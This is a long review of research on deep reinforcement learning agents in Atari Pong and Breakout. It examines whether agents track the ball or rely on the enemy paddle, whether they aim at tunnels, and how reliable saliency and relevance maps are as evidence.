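Random starts would be the easiest test to run, but the results would be the hardest to interpret. An agent that plays one fixed sequence from the first frame should fail if the match begins after a random wait. However, the rest of the match is still deterministic, so an agent could recognise where it is and continue a memorised sequence from there. Machado and colleagues expect methods like the Brute to do well even with random starts. A good score would therefore rule out only an agent that replays one fixed sequence regardless of what is on the screen.

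Sticky actions disturb the whole match, but the score alone would again be a poor guide to whether the agent is watching the game. Pong is one of only three games, out of 60, in which Machado and colleagues found that both the deep Q-network and a simpler learning method scored lower with sticky actions than in earlier published results. A paddle that moves one frame late may hit the ball at a different point and send it off at a different angle, which would spoil some shots even for an attentive player. The commands the agent sends after a delay would be more informative. An agent that is watching the game should adjust its next moves to make up for the lost frame, while one repeating a memorized sequence should continue it unchanged.

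Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would test the memory objection most directly. A researcher could start blurring when the ball leaves the enemy paddle and let the agent's memory update from the blurred frames. If the agent is tracking the ball, the effect on its moves should grow with the number of blurred frames, as in the example above, but if it has memorized the shot, it should still make it. Blurring a patch of the same size around another small object for the same number of frames would show how much of the effect comes from blurred frames being unfamiliar to the agent.

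These tests would not show whether the agent has overfitted to its opponent. An agent could follow the ball perfectly and still depend on a shot that works only because of how this enemy paddle moves. It never met another opponent in training, and preparing for one would not have raised its score. To test this, a programmer would have to change how the enemy paddle moves or replace it with another player. Hausknecht and Stone suggest two-player games as perhaps the best long-term remedy for determinism in Atari, since the other player would supply the randomness.

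## Pong: following the enemy paddle instead of the ball

A Pong agent can depend on its opponent without memorising any shots. The enemy paddle moves up and down with the ball, so the agent can position its own paddle by watching the enemy's. This works as long as the enemy paddle stays visible and keeps following the ball.

Saliency maps had looked reassuring in this case, although retellings sometimes credit them with exposing the shortcut. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered it in an agent whose decisions a person can read as rules, as they report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They then altered the game and found that ordinary agents, which learn from pixels, failed too.

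### Reassuring maps and a suspicious rule

The maps for the pixel agents marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, because a good player has to hit the ball with one paddle and send it past the other. Delfosse and colleagues write that the maps suggested the agents were acting for the right reasons.

The maps did mark the enemy paddle, but an agent that looks at the paddle to aim past it could produce the same map as one that looks at it to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues question the faithfulness of such maps, and also their granularity, because the maps mark pixels rather than relations between objects. The second criticism seems better supported. A poster for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a later study of altered Atari games by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, goes further and lists importance maps among the methods that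 "fail to detect these misalignments".

The agent that revealed the shortcut receives a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels. A program called OCAtari supplies the list, which includes the objects' current and previous positions, sizes and colours. Simple formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, uses these numbers to choose an action. After training, Delfosse and colleagues convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

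Every number in the tree has a name, so a person can follow a decision step by step. A rule might be "if the enemy paddle is more than ten pixels higher than mine, move up". In the Pong position that Delfosse and colleagues show, the agent based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They concluded that it ignored the ball's position "at least to a certain degree".

That qualification is sensible, because Delfosse and colleagues show the path for one position, and the agent could use the ball in others. The tree is also only a copy of the trained network, and it describes the object-based agent, not the pixel agents. It was useful because it suggested a specific cue. After seeing the tree, they looked at how the enemy moves and designed a test for both kinds of agent.

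They call the problem "goal misalignment", but a spurious cue explains their evidence at least as well, since the agent may still be trying to return the ball. Showing a proxy goal would require evidence that the agent aims to stay level with the enemy even when it can see that the ball is elsewhere.

### Why the enemy paddle works as a cue

The game moves the enemy paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line, was 0.996. The Spearman and Kendall rank correlations were 0.995 and 0.964.

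The enemy paddle's height predicts the ball's height closely, with a correlation of 0.996. The agent's paddle can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height were spread evenly over the same range, its standard deviation would be about 45 pixels, and predicting it from the enemy paddle would leave a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so it reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. If the errors followed a bell curve, an agent that centred its paddle on this prediction would meet the ball about 95 per cent of the time.

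This explains how an agent could return the ball, but winning points takes more precision. According to Delfosse and colleagues, a shot likely to beat the enemy has to come off the outer 3 pixels at either end of the paddle. An error of 4 pixels is large compared with that target. A winning agent therefore probably also uses some information from the ball, or corrects for the enemy's delay, which should be fairly regular.

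The enemy paddle may also be easier to see than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues note that the ball can flicker because of how the game draws it, and suggest that this is why their agent preferred the paddle.

Close agreement between two cues also makes it hard for training to choose between them. Suppose an analyst uses recorded play to fit a simple rule for where the agent's paddle should go:

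target height = w(ball) × ball height + w(enemy) × enemy height

The variance inflation factor, a standard quantity in statistics, gives the amount by which the correlation r between the two cues increases the uncertainty of each weight:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

If the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle have a correlation of r = 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²), or about 50, times what it would be if the heights were uncorrelated, and its standard error is about seven times as large. At the measured correlation of 0.996, the variance is about 125 times as large. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but give very little information about how to divide it between ball and enemy.

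An agent adjusts its weights gradually over millions of frames, so a shortage of data is not the main difficulty, but gradual training has a similar problem. If we train the rule above in small steps to reduce the squared error, with both heights measured in standard deviations, errors in the sum of the weights shrink at a rate proportional to 1 + r, and errors in their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At r = 0.99, training corrects the sum 199 times as fast as the difference.

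Suppose the correct weights are 1 for the ball and 0 for the enemy paddle, and training starts with 0.1 for the ball and 0.5 for the enemy paddle. The sum is 0.4 too low, so training soon adds about 0.2 to each weight, which gives 0.3 and 0.7. The rule now places the agent's paddle almost correctly, although more than two-thirds of the weight is on the enemy paddle. The remaining error is too small to change the weights much, so the split stays close to where the starting values left it.

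The figure of 199 should not be taken literally, because a real agent is not a linear rule with two inputs. The correlation also comes from a random agent's games, and it is probably lower in a skilled agent's games, because a skilled agent wins points by sending the ball where the enemy paddle can't reach it. But the ball and the enemy paddle separate this way while the ball is flying away from the agent, when the agent has less need to know where the ball is. Every agent also plays more or less at random early in training, when it first has to learn which objects matter.

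### An earlier suspicion

In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) mention that the computer opponent in Atari Pong tracks the ball at all times. They built their own version of the game for an exhibit in which visitors would play against a trained network. Three years later, Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless described the enemy's habit of following the ball as "previously unknown".

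They wrote two opponents. One always followed the ball. The other followed it only while it was approaching, and moved up or down at random once the ball was heading for the agent. Their network had a single layer of 200 units and received the difference between two successive frames. Against the opponent that always followed the ball, the network often reached the winning score of 21 after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the other, it never scored more than 15, even after 10,000 rounds.

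Neuwirth and Riley then tested the network that had trained against the constant follower by playing it against the partial follower and people. It did no better than random moves. They suspected that it had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was.

This test disrupts the cue, because the partial follower's paddle moves at random exactly when the agent has to predict where the ball is going, but the new opponent also returns the ball from different places and at different angles. Neuwirth and Riley acknowledge that their agents often did badly against unfamiliar opponents because they met situations that had never come up in training. They did not hide the paddle or otherwise separate the two explanations, so they could only suspect that the agents were following it.

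Their attempted remedy fits that suspicion. If the network relied on the paddle because the ball was hard to see, a more visible ball should help. They increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6, and the resulting agent outperformed all their others and could compete with a human player. Earlier, a slow ball could appear in the same place in two successive frames, so subtracting one frame from the other erased it. Shrinking the picture also made the ball blink in and out of view on some paths. They had fixed both faults by skipping frames and using a somewhat larger ball, but the faults show how easily the most important object can disappear from a network's input. The flicker in the Atari game might have a similar effect.

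### Hiding the enemy and freezing it

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents relied on the enemy paddle by making it invisible to them. The paddle still worked as before, so the ball behaved normally.

Delfosse and colleagues trained three pixel agents and three object-based agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. The three agents of each kind had different random starting points and trained for 20 million frames with sticky actions, meaning the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one. The researchers averaged the results over 60 games. The score in Pong is the agent's points minus the enemy's, so it runs from −21 to 21. In the normal game, the pixel agents averaged 16.4 and the object-based agents 17.2, both a little above the human score of 14.6.

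When the enemy paddle was hidden, both kinds of agent and a deep Q-network fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the normal game. Delfosse and colleagues chart and describe these drops but don't give exact scores.

The pixel agents had never encountered a screen without an enemy paddle, so the unfamiliar image may have disrupted their play even if they had been tracking the ball all along. The object-based agent may have had a similar problem. If its program filled in zeros for the missing object, for instance, the agent would have received a false position rather than none.

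Freezing the enemy paddle avoids this difficulty. The paddle stays still while the ball flies towards the agent and moves again only after the agent hits the ball. All the usual objects remain on the screen, and the opponent should, if anything, be easier to beat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports exact scores for this version, which it calls "Lazy Enemy" and credits to Delfosse and colleagues.

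Blüml and colleagues tested three kinds of agent that receive the full picture: one trained with PPO, a deep Q-network, and C51, a variant of the deep Q-network that predicts the distribution of future rewards instead of their average. They also tested agents that receive lists of objects and agents that receive masked pictures, in which a program blacks out everything except the objects. All the agents trained only in the normal game, for 40 million frames. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from 30 games, ten with each of three trained agents.

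| Agent | Normal game | Enemy frozen | Enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, full picture | 21.00 | −4.38 | – |
| Deep Q-network, full picture | 21.00 | 3.44 | – |
| C51, full picture | 20.81 | 18.00 | – |
| PPO, objects shown as they look | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| PPO, objects as white boxes | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| PPO, boxes shaded by type of object | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| PPO, a separate layer for each type | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
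| PPO, list of objects | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

Freezing the enemy paddle addresses much of the objection, because nothing is missing from the screen. The score of the PPO agent that saw the full image still fell by about 25 points, and the deep Q-network's fell by about 18. The agent that received a list of objects lost every point, which is consistent with the rule Delfosse and colleagues had found in their decision tree.

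The results also show that not every agent depends on the shortcut. C51 lost fewer than three points, so it either followed the ball or could switch to it. The PPO agent's score of −4 corresponds to losing a match 17–21, which still means winning more than two points in five.

The frozen paddle may explain that partial success. It stops where the enemy last hit the ball, so it shows the height at which the ball started. If the ball flies fairly level, it will arrive near that height, and an agent that follows the paddle will be in roughly the right place. The agent will be out of position when the ball comes in at a steep angle. If so, the agent could rely heavily on the enemy paddle and still return a fair number of shots.

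Freezing the enemy also creates unfamiliar situations, which could explain the drop in score. An enemy that starts moving late will hit the ball from unusual positions, but this probably isn't the cause, because the agent that saw the objects with their normal appearance faced the same frozen enemy and still scored 20. The ball and the paddle are also often at different heights, which almost never happened in training. This is harder to dismiss as a cause, but an agent that used only the ball wouldn't be affected by where the paddle was. The drop therefore shows that the enemy's position influences the agent, though not that the agent moves towards it.

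All four kinds of masked agent had the enemy paddle in their pictures throughout training, yet they scored a perfect 21 when it was hidden. So hiding the paddle doesn't necessarily ruin a network that learns from pictures. But the comparison is indirect, because these networks trained on much simpler pictures than the agents that collapsed, and Blüml and colleagues give no hidden-enemy score for the PPO agent that sees the full picture.

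Three of the four masked agents did much worse when the enemy paddle was frozen than when it was hidden. We would expect this if the agents used both the ball and the enemy paddle. When the paddle is hidden, they can rely only on the ball, but a frozen paddle is still a misleading cue.

A more direct test would move the enemy paddle only in the picture that the agent receives, leaving the game itself unchanged. If a program drew the enemy paddle 30 pixels too high while the ball approached, an agent that follows the ball should put its own paddle in the usual place, and one that follows the enemy should put it about 30 pixels too high. An agent that uses both might end up in between, so a shift of 20 pixels would suggest that the enemy's height has about two-thirds of the influence. Repeating this with many displacements would check whether the agent's paddle moves in proportion. Neither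 team reports such a test, or any measurement of where the agent's paddle goes when the enemy freezes.

### Removing the cue

The object-based agent was easy to repair because its designers could delete the enemy from its list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues did this and also removed details that have no use in Pong, such as colours, but kept positions, distances and velocities. They then trained new agents, which averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the enemy. The new agents also played well when the enemy was invisible.

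These agents' success against the invisible enemy was expected, since the enemy was never part of their input. Their score in the normal game is more informative, because it shows that an agent can win at Pong without knowing where its opponent is. The ball's position was enough, and the first agents could have learned to use it.

A pixel agent has no list of objects from which its designers could delete the enemy, but they could paint over the paddle during training or let the agent practise against a frozen enemy, so that the cue no longer works. According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work showed that pixel agents trained in altered versions of a game do as well there as other agents do in the original. The failure therefore comes from the agents' training conditions, and the network design can play without the cue.

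Delfosse and colleagues also tried changing the reward. In ordinary Pong, a beginner rarely wins points. The paddle has six useful pixels, three at each end, and its position varies over 156 pixels. The enemy returns about 22 per cent of the shots hit with the useful pixels, so a random attempt has about a 3 per cent chance of winning the point (6/156 × 0.78). In their experiment, a random player needed about 2,230 steps to win a point. When they added a penalty that grew with the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, a beginner made a winning shot about every 820 steps.

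They say that agents trained with this penalty do not rely on the enemy, but they give no scores from the altered games to support this. The enemy paddle's position is still as correlated with the ball's as before, so an agent could avoid most of the penalty by following the enemy paddle. The penalty may still help because it makes small errors matter. Under the normal scoring, it makes little difference whether the ball meets the paddle 2 pixels from the centre or 4, but with the penalty the agent is penalised for those extra 2 pixels at every step. That would make training more likely to produce an agent that follows the ball instead of the enemy paddle, whose position differs from the ball's by a few pixels.

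Blüml and colleagues present their masks as a simpler remedy because a designer doesn't have to decide which objects matter. They argue that once the program removes the background, a network built to look for local patterns will tend to link the agent's paddle with the ball that bounces off it. They see this as evidence against the claim that solving the problem requires named objects and relations.

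The masks reduce the drop, but they leave the enemy paddle in the picture and its correlation with the ball unchanged, so the network need not rely on the ball. With the enemy frozen, the 95 per cent interval ran from −2 to 20 for the agents that saw white boxes and from −1 to 20 for those with a separate layer for each type of object. There were only three trained agents of each kind, so these wide intervals probably mean that some relied on the paddle much more than others of the same kind, although all were perfect in the normal game. We should expect such differences when the paddle and ball are correlated, because training does little to change how much an agent initially relies on each. Anyone who uses masks as a repair would still have to test each agent.

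### Attention to combinations of objects

Ordinary saliency maps may be too coarse to show how an agent combines information about the ball and the enemy paddle, and a more detailed measure might do better. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) develops one from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used for Video Pinball.

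An ordinary relevance map adds up the contributions of all the neurons in the network. If both the ball and the enemy paddle are bright, the map doesn't show whether the same neurons respond to both. Beylier and colleagues therefore look at the last layer before the output and select the neurons that together account for 90 per cent of the relevance. They make a separate map for each of these neurons and record which objects it covers. A map covers an object if the object's average relevance is more than a quarter of the strongest object's in that map. A neuron counts towards a combination, such as ball and enemy paddle, only if no object outside the combination has any relevance. They average the results over 150 frames.

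Researchers examined neurons in agents trained on three versions of Pong that they had written, with 50 agents for each version. The first was the ordinary game, the second added a ball that earned no points, and the third had two balls that both earned points. In all three, the neurons responded mainly to the balls alone, to the balls together with the agent's own paddle, or to the balls together with the opponent's paddle. During training, attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late, at about the time the scores improved.

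Neurons that respond to both the ball and the opponent's paddle might help the agent aim past its opponent, or they might combine the heights of the ball and the paddle into one estimate of where the ball is. The metric can't distinguish these uses because it measures which objects a neuron responds to, not what the neuron computes from them.

Beylier and colleagues did check their measure against behaviour, but for a different question. They sent two balls towards the agent on 100 pairs of paths, timed to arrive together but too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents' relative attention to the two balls matched which ball they tended to hit. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still attended to it somewhat and sometimes tried to hit it.

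The match between attention and behaviour is encouraging, but these tests did not alter the opponent's paddle. Freezing it would be a useful next step, especially with so many trained agents to compare. If attention to the opponent's paddle indicates the shortcut, the agents that attend to it most should lose the most points when it is frozen. Otherwise, the attention probably serves another purpose, such as aiming.

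### Strong agents with poor models of the ball

Other research has found agents that play well even though part of their system represents the ball badly. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from earlier frames and actions. During training, each agent alternates between playing the real game, updating its world model and practising inside the model's predictions.

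Lu and colleagues froze each world model after training and let a separate Pong agent play in it. They saw balls disappear, reverse direction in mid-flight and pass through things they should have bounced off. In one model the player's paddle disappeared, and in another it failed to respond properly to commands.

They then trained new agents from scratch inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game. The STORM agent had scored 18.7, but its replacement scored −21.0, the lowest possible score. Simulus fell from 20.8 to −11.6, DIAMOND from 19.7 to −9.6 and TWISTER from 17.7 to −13.3. DreamerV3, already a weak player, fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

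These results are about prediction, and they don't show that the agents couldn't detect the ball. An agent in the real game receives a new frame at every step, so it can respond to the ball's actual position even if its world model would soon lose track of it. A good score at Pong is therefore poor evidence that every part of the system represents the ball accurately. The results also don't show that the original agents followed the enemy paddle, because Lu and colleagues did not hide or freeze it.

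Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may need to be accurate only about situations close to the agent's current play, because training keeps correcting it with new experience. They tested this by freezing the models at different stages while the agents kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER showed a weaker effect, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM's results followed no steady pattern. The explanation therefore seems to apply to only some of the agents.

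Lu and colleagues also suspected that the ball gets too little weight in training because it is so small. Suppose a model predicts a picture of 4,096 pixels perfectly except that it leaves out a ball of 8 pixels, with an error of 1 on each. The average squared error is 8/4,096, or about 0.002, so drawing the ball would barely reduce it. They added a penalty equal to the average error over the ball's pixels alone, which is 1 in this example. Even weighted at one tenth, this penalty makes the total error for leaving out the ball about 50 times as large as before.

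To test the change, they trained world models with and without the penalty on the same recorded games, then trained agents inside them. The average score in the real game rose by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the five designs, while STORM stayed at −21. Most of the improved agents still lost heavily, and the best average was −1.0. Someone also has to decide in advance that the ball is the object that matters, much as Delfosse and colleagues had to decide that the enemy paddle didn't matter.

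## Breakout: does the agent aim at the tunnel?

In Breakout, saliency maps suggested that agents had learned a strategy that good human players also use. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. The strategy is to clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball can slip through and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, hitting one brick after another without the player having to return it.

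Researchers at DeepMind speculated in 2015 that a strong agent was learning to dig such tunnels, and several teams have since watched agents do it. It is less clear whether an agent aims at a tunnel wherever it is, or habitually hits the ball to one part of the wall, which eventually opens a tunnel there. Every game starts with a complete wall, so both ways of playing can earn the same score.

### Relevance during training

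Lapuschkin and colleagues made LRP maps of a deep Q-network playing Breakout. Early in the game, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle lit up only briefly as the ball came down to it. The ball doubles its speed when it first hits the third row of bricks. After that, the agent sent the ball towards the leftmost column, and relevance appeared there as well as on the ball. Once the tunnel opened, a cloud of relevance stayed above the wall, even while the ball was below it. Lapuschkin and colleagues took the cloud as clear evidence of the agent's strategy.

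The cloud might instead reflect a promising position, as any relevance drawn from a Q-value can. Their own figures leave room for this reading. They calculated how far apart the Q-values of the available actions were:

Δq = (highest Q-value − lowest Q-value) / highest Q-value

For the fully trained network, Δq was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act. The rest of the time, the maps showed what contributed to a forecast that hardly depended on the agent's next move.

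To find out when the tunnel became relevant, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks for 200 epochs, each of 100,000 updates to the weights, and saved a copy after every epoch. They ran all the copies on the same frames, taken from a game by a fully trained network, so even a beginner that had never opened a tunnel received pictures of one. For each object they then calculated the relative relevance:

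r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object with r = 1 has the same relevance per pixel as the frame average. If an object covers 12 of the 7,056 pixels and holds 6 per cent of the relevance, then r = 0.06 × 7,056/12, or about 35. The same 6 per cent spread over a tunnel of 120 pixels would give only about 3.5, so r measures how concentrated an object's relevance is, not how much it has in total. The calculation divides by the frame's total relevance because better-trained networks predict higher Q-values, which would otherwise make every object seem to gain relevance.

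The ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the ball came first because its position directly signals a coming gain or loss in score, while moving the paddle affects the score only later. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, at about the time the networks started trying to dig, and levelled off around epoch 80.

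Two variations suggest that a gap in the wall does not gain relevance merely because it is there. A network with one fully connected layer instead of two began responding to the ball and paddle very early, but it returned only three out of four balls, and the tunnel never gained much relevance. The size of the replay memory, which stores past moves to use as training examples, also mattered. With room for 5 million moves instead of 1 million, the tunnel gained relevance later and more abruptly, perhaps because poorly played early games stayed in memory longer. With room for only 50,000, the tunnel's relevance began rising earlier, but the rise was weaker and more gradual.

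But Lapuschkin and colleagues counted only the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns as "tunnel". Their agent dug on the left, so in these frames the tunnel and the left edge of the wall are the same place. A rising r could therefore mean that the agent has learned what a tunnel is useful for, or that it has learned to associate the left edge with reward.

The result also depended on the choice of map. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with gradient maps, the tunnel received no weight in any of the six runs, and the saliency lay around the ball rather than on it. They count this in favour of LRP because it showed the change of strategy and the gradient did not. That argument assumes that the network was using the tunnel, which is the point in doubt. LRP could also have assigned relevance to the tunnel by accident. In the shrunken picture a column of bricks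 is about four pixels wide, half the width of the patches over which LRP spreads relevance, so some of the tunnel's share may belong to the bricks beside it.

### The agent that never restarts

Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the agent's play showed an appropriate "understanding" of the game, but they also found a failure that doesn't fit that description well. After losing a ball, a player has to press the fire button to get a new one, and the agent usually doesn't press it unless its paddle is roughly in the centre.

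They recorded one such case with the agent's random actions switched off. As the ball fell, the agent moved the paddle right to meet it, and relevance on the paddle peaked. The ball got past and left the screen, with the paddle half hidden at the right-hand edge. The agent kept choosing "right", but the paddle could not move any further, so the picture stopped changing and the four stacked frames became identical. Because a network without memory always gives the same output for the same input, the agent never chose another action and the game never resumed. By then, relevance on the paddle had dropped to almost nothing.

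This fault is hard to see in ordinary play because one action in ten is random. With four actions to choose from, the agent randomly presses fire in 2.5 per cent of decisions (0.10/4), or about once in 40. Each decision lasts four frames, so the average wait is under three seconds at 60 frames a second, and the fault barely affects the score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the agent had too little experience of losing the ball late in the game, when few bricks are left. It had learned to press fire to restart in front of a full wall, but not a nearly empty one. An agent with this gap could still aim carefully at tunnels. But this agent's ability to restart depends on how the screen usually looks at that moment, and its ability to tunnel might similarly depend on the tunnel being in its usual place.

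### Turning a map into a testable claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked how often researchers check such readings. They reviewed 90 papers connected with four kinds of saliency map and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only three came with further evidence.

In one of the three cases, the evidence was more saliency maps from further runs of the game. In the other two, the researchers changed the game's picture. For example, they suspected that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man was repeating memorised moves, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it.

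The 7 per cent share is a rough guide at best, because more than a third of the claims come from a single paper. The survey also excludes LRP, so it omits the Breakout study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. It includes the claims by Greydanus and colleagues about the kill shot in Pong and a "tunneling mode" in Breakout. Their agent's saliency map showed little activity at one moment, but 20 frames later the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for another 70 frames.

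That brightness was in the map for the critic's reward estimate. During training, the actor's map came to centre on the ball and the paddle. So the tunnel region clearly affected the network's reward estimate, but its effect on where the network sent the ball is much less clear.

Atrey and colleagues object that many claims of this sort could never turn out to be false. One of their examples comes from Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, who wrote that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is hard to think of an observation that would show the agent had not misunderstood. Atrey and colleagues propose a template instead:

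{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, the template gives the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The template separates what the map contains from what the researcher infers, which makes each inference testable. If the agent identifies tunnels as such, moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it.

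Blurring cannot test whether the agent aims at the tunnel, because it alters the image but leaves the tunnel in place. Atrey and colleagues wanted to change the game's state and have the game draw the resulting image. They used a version of Breakout rewritten by Foley, Tosch and colleagues (*ToyBox*, 2018), which lets researchers pause the game, edit its state and resume it. The copy is not exact, since nobody has the original source code. But when Tosch, Clary and colleagues (*Toybox*, 2019) trained 30 agents in the copy and 30 in the original, the two groups performed similarly.

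### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained their Breakout agent with A2C, an actor-critic method, for 40 million steps. They took a frame in which the region around a tunnel was bright on the saliency map and mirrored the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side. In a second version they also mirrored the ball and the paddle, which kept every distance between the objects the same, so an agent that treats both sides of the screen alike should have produced a mirrored map. The saliency did not carry over to the new tunnel in either version.

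They also slid the bricks sideways by a few pixels at a time. Saliency on the tunnel faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained the difference, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left. They concluded that the tunnel and the saliency were "confounded by location", or at least that both depended heavily on it.

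The network's design makes this result less surprising. Its first layers apply the same pattern detectors everywhere, so they can respond to a gap in any part of the wall, but the fully connected layer after them has separate weights for each position. If the agent nearly always opens its tunnel in one place, training adjusts the weights for a gap there but rarely those for gaps elsewhere.

The test refutes the claim that this agent recognises a tunnel as such and responds to it in the same way wherever it appears. Atrey and colleagues write in one place that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels", but elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the presence of the tunnel was not responsible for the saliency. To show that, they would have had to fill in the tunnel at its original position and find the region just as bright. They do not report doing so, and the brightness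 may have required a gap in that particular position.

They also measured the saliency after each change, but not where the agent then sent the ball. The critic and actor can respond to different things, so the agent might have aimed at the new tunnel even though the map didn't highlight it, or ignored a tunnel that the map did highlight.

### Where the ball goes

Foley and colleagues had already tested the behaviour directly. For each brick, they set up a board with all the other bricks in that column removed, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. They tested two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. Each agent got 30 attempts at each board, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes' play, and they recorded how many steps it needed to hit the remaining brick.

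An agent that looks for tunnels should complete them fairly quickly anywhere on the board. But the median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one with more training sent it to the centre column. Tosch and colleagues repeated the test with an agent trained for 50 million steps and again found one central column that the agent cleared very quickly. The column to its left and some bricks at the upper left took longer, and the remaining bricks took longer still, with little difference among them.

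The long times might only show that the agents couldn't aim well enough. Foley and colleagues also tried boards with a single brick left, and the agents were slow to hit many of those too, even though they almost certainly had a reason to aim for the brick, since hitting it was the only way to score. However, both teams saw the agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like, which suggests a habit, because poor aim would scatter the shots.

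Agents evidently differ in where they usually dig. The deep Q-network that Zahavy and colleagues studied dug on the left. They sorted 120,000 game positions by the activity in the network's last hidden layer and found that positions from the digging phase formed their own groups. Once the agent entered these groups, it stayed in them until the left tunnel was open. The predicted reward rose as the bricks in the tunnel disappeared and was highest when the tunnel opened. Like the agent that never restarted, this one did badly on a nearly empty board, where the ball kept bouncing along a fixed path without hitting a brick.

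Zahavy and colleagues describe the digging as a sub-task with a clear beginning and end, but a habit of hitting left would produce the same evidence as a plan. The predicted reward should rise as the wall gets thinner, because the network has learned from experience what usually follows, and the positions would group together because they look alike.

### Different agents, different maps

The case against tunnel-aiming comes from agents trained with A2C and PPO, while Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a deep Q-network. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difference matters in Breakout. They trained ten agents with each of four methods, using the same network design, and measured what share of the LRP relevance fell on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. At first, relevance moved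 from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle in all four kinds of agent. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60 per cent in deep Q-networks and a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20 per cent in the A2C and PPO agents.

Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. The deep Q-networks and the QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. The difference in the maps therefore matched a real difference in how much the agents relied on the bricks. Gradient and perturbation maps also showed that the deep Q-networks relied heavily on the bricks, so this finding does not depend on LRP.

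Atrey and colleagues studied an A2C agent that responds little to the bricks, which makes it a poor test of whether agents learn a concept of tunnels. They say they chose the agent arbitrarily, because they wanted to test a way of explaining agents. They also did not use LRP, so their results do not directly contradict those of Lapuschkin and colleagues, and a deep Q-network might do better when the tunnel moves. But recolouring the bricks does not show that it would, because a network could depend on the bricks to estimate its future score, or to predict where the ball will bounce, without aiming at a gap.

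Nobody appears to have published an experiment that moves the tunnel for a deep Q-network and records the relevance on the tunnel, the predicted reward, and where the ball next reaches the wall. If the agent aims at tunnels, all three should follow the tunnel to its new place. If it values tunnels but has learned only one shot, the relevance and the predicted reward may follow while the ball still goes to the left. If it has learned only that hitting the left side leads to reward, none of the three will follow the tunnel.

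The available evidence suggests that the agents hit from habit rather than aim at the tunnel, at least those whose shots researchers have measured. Nikulin and colleagues, who built agents with their own attention maps, similarly speculated in 2019 that one of these agents had no general concept of digging and simply struck wherever it had struck before. Atrey and colleagues included this guess among the claims they collected. In normal play such a habit does almost no harm, because repeated hits on one spot open a tunnel anyway. Even on a board with a tunnel ready on the right, an agent that always hits left would keep clearing bricks and reach the top of the wall a little later. A researcher who looked only at its final score could easily miss the difference.

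## Scores, timers and scenery as cues

In some Atari games, saliency maps have highlighted things that a player never has to look at, such as the score, a clock or the clouds in the background. These change steadily during play, so an agent can use them to tell how far the game has progressed. If every game unfolds the same way, that may be all the agent needs to choose its actions. But the stage of the game can also be a good reason to play differently, so a highlighted score or clock isn't necessarily a sign of a fault.

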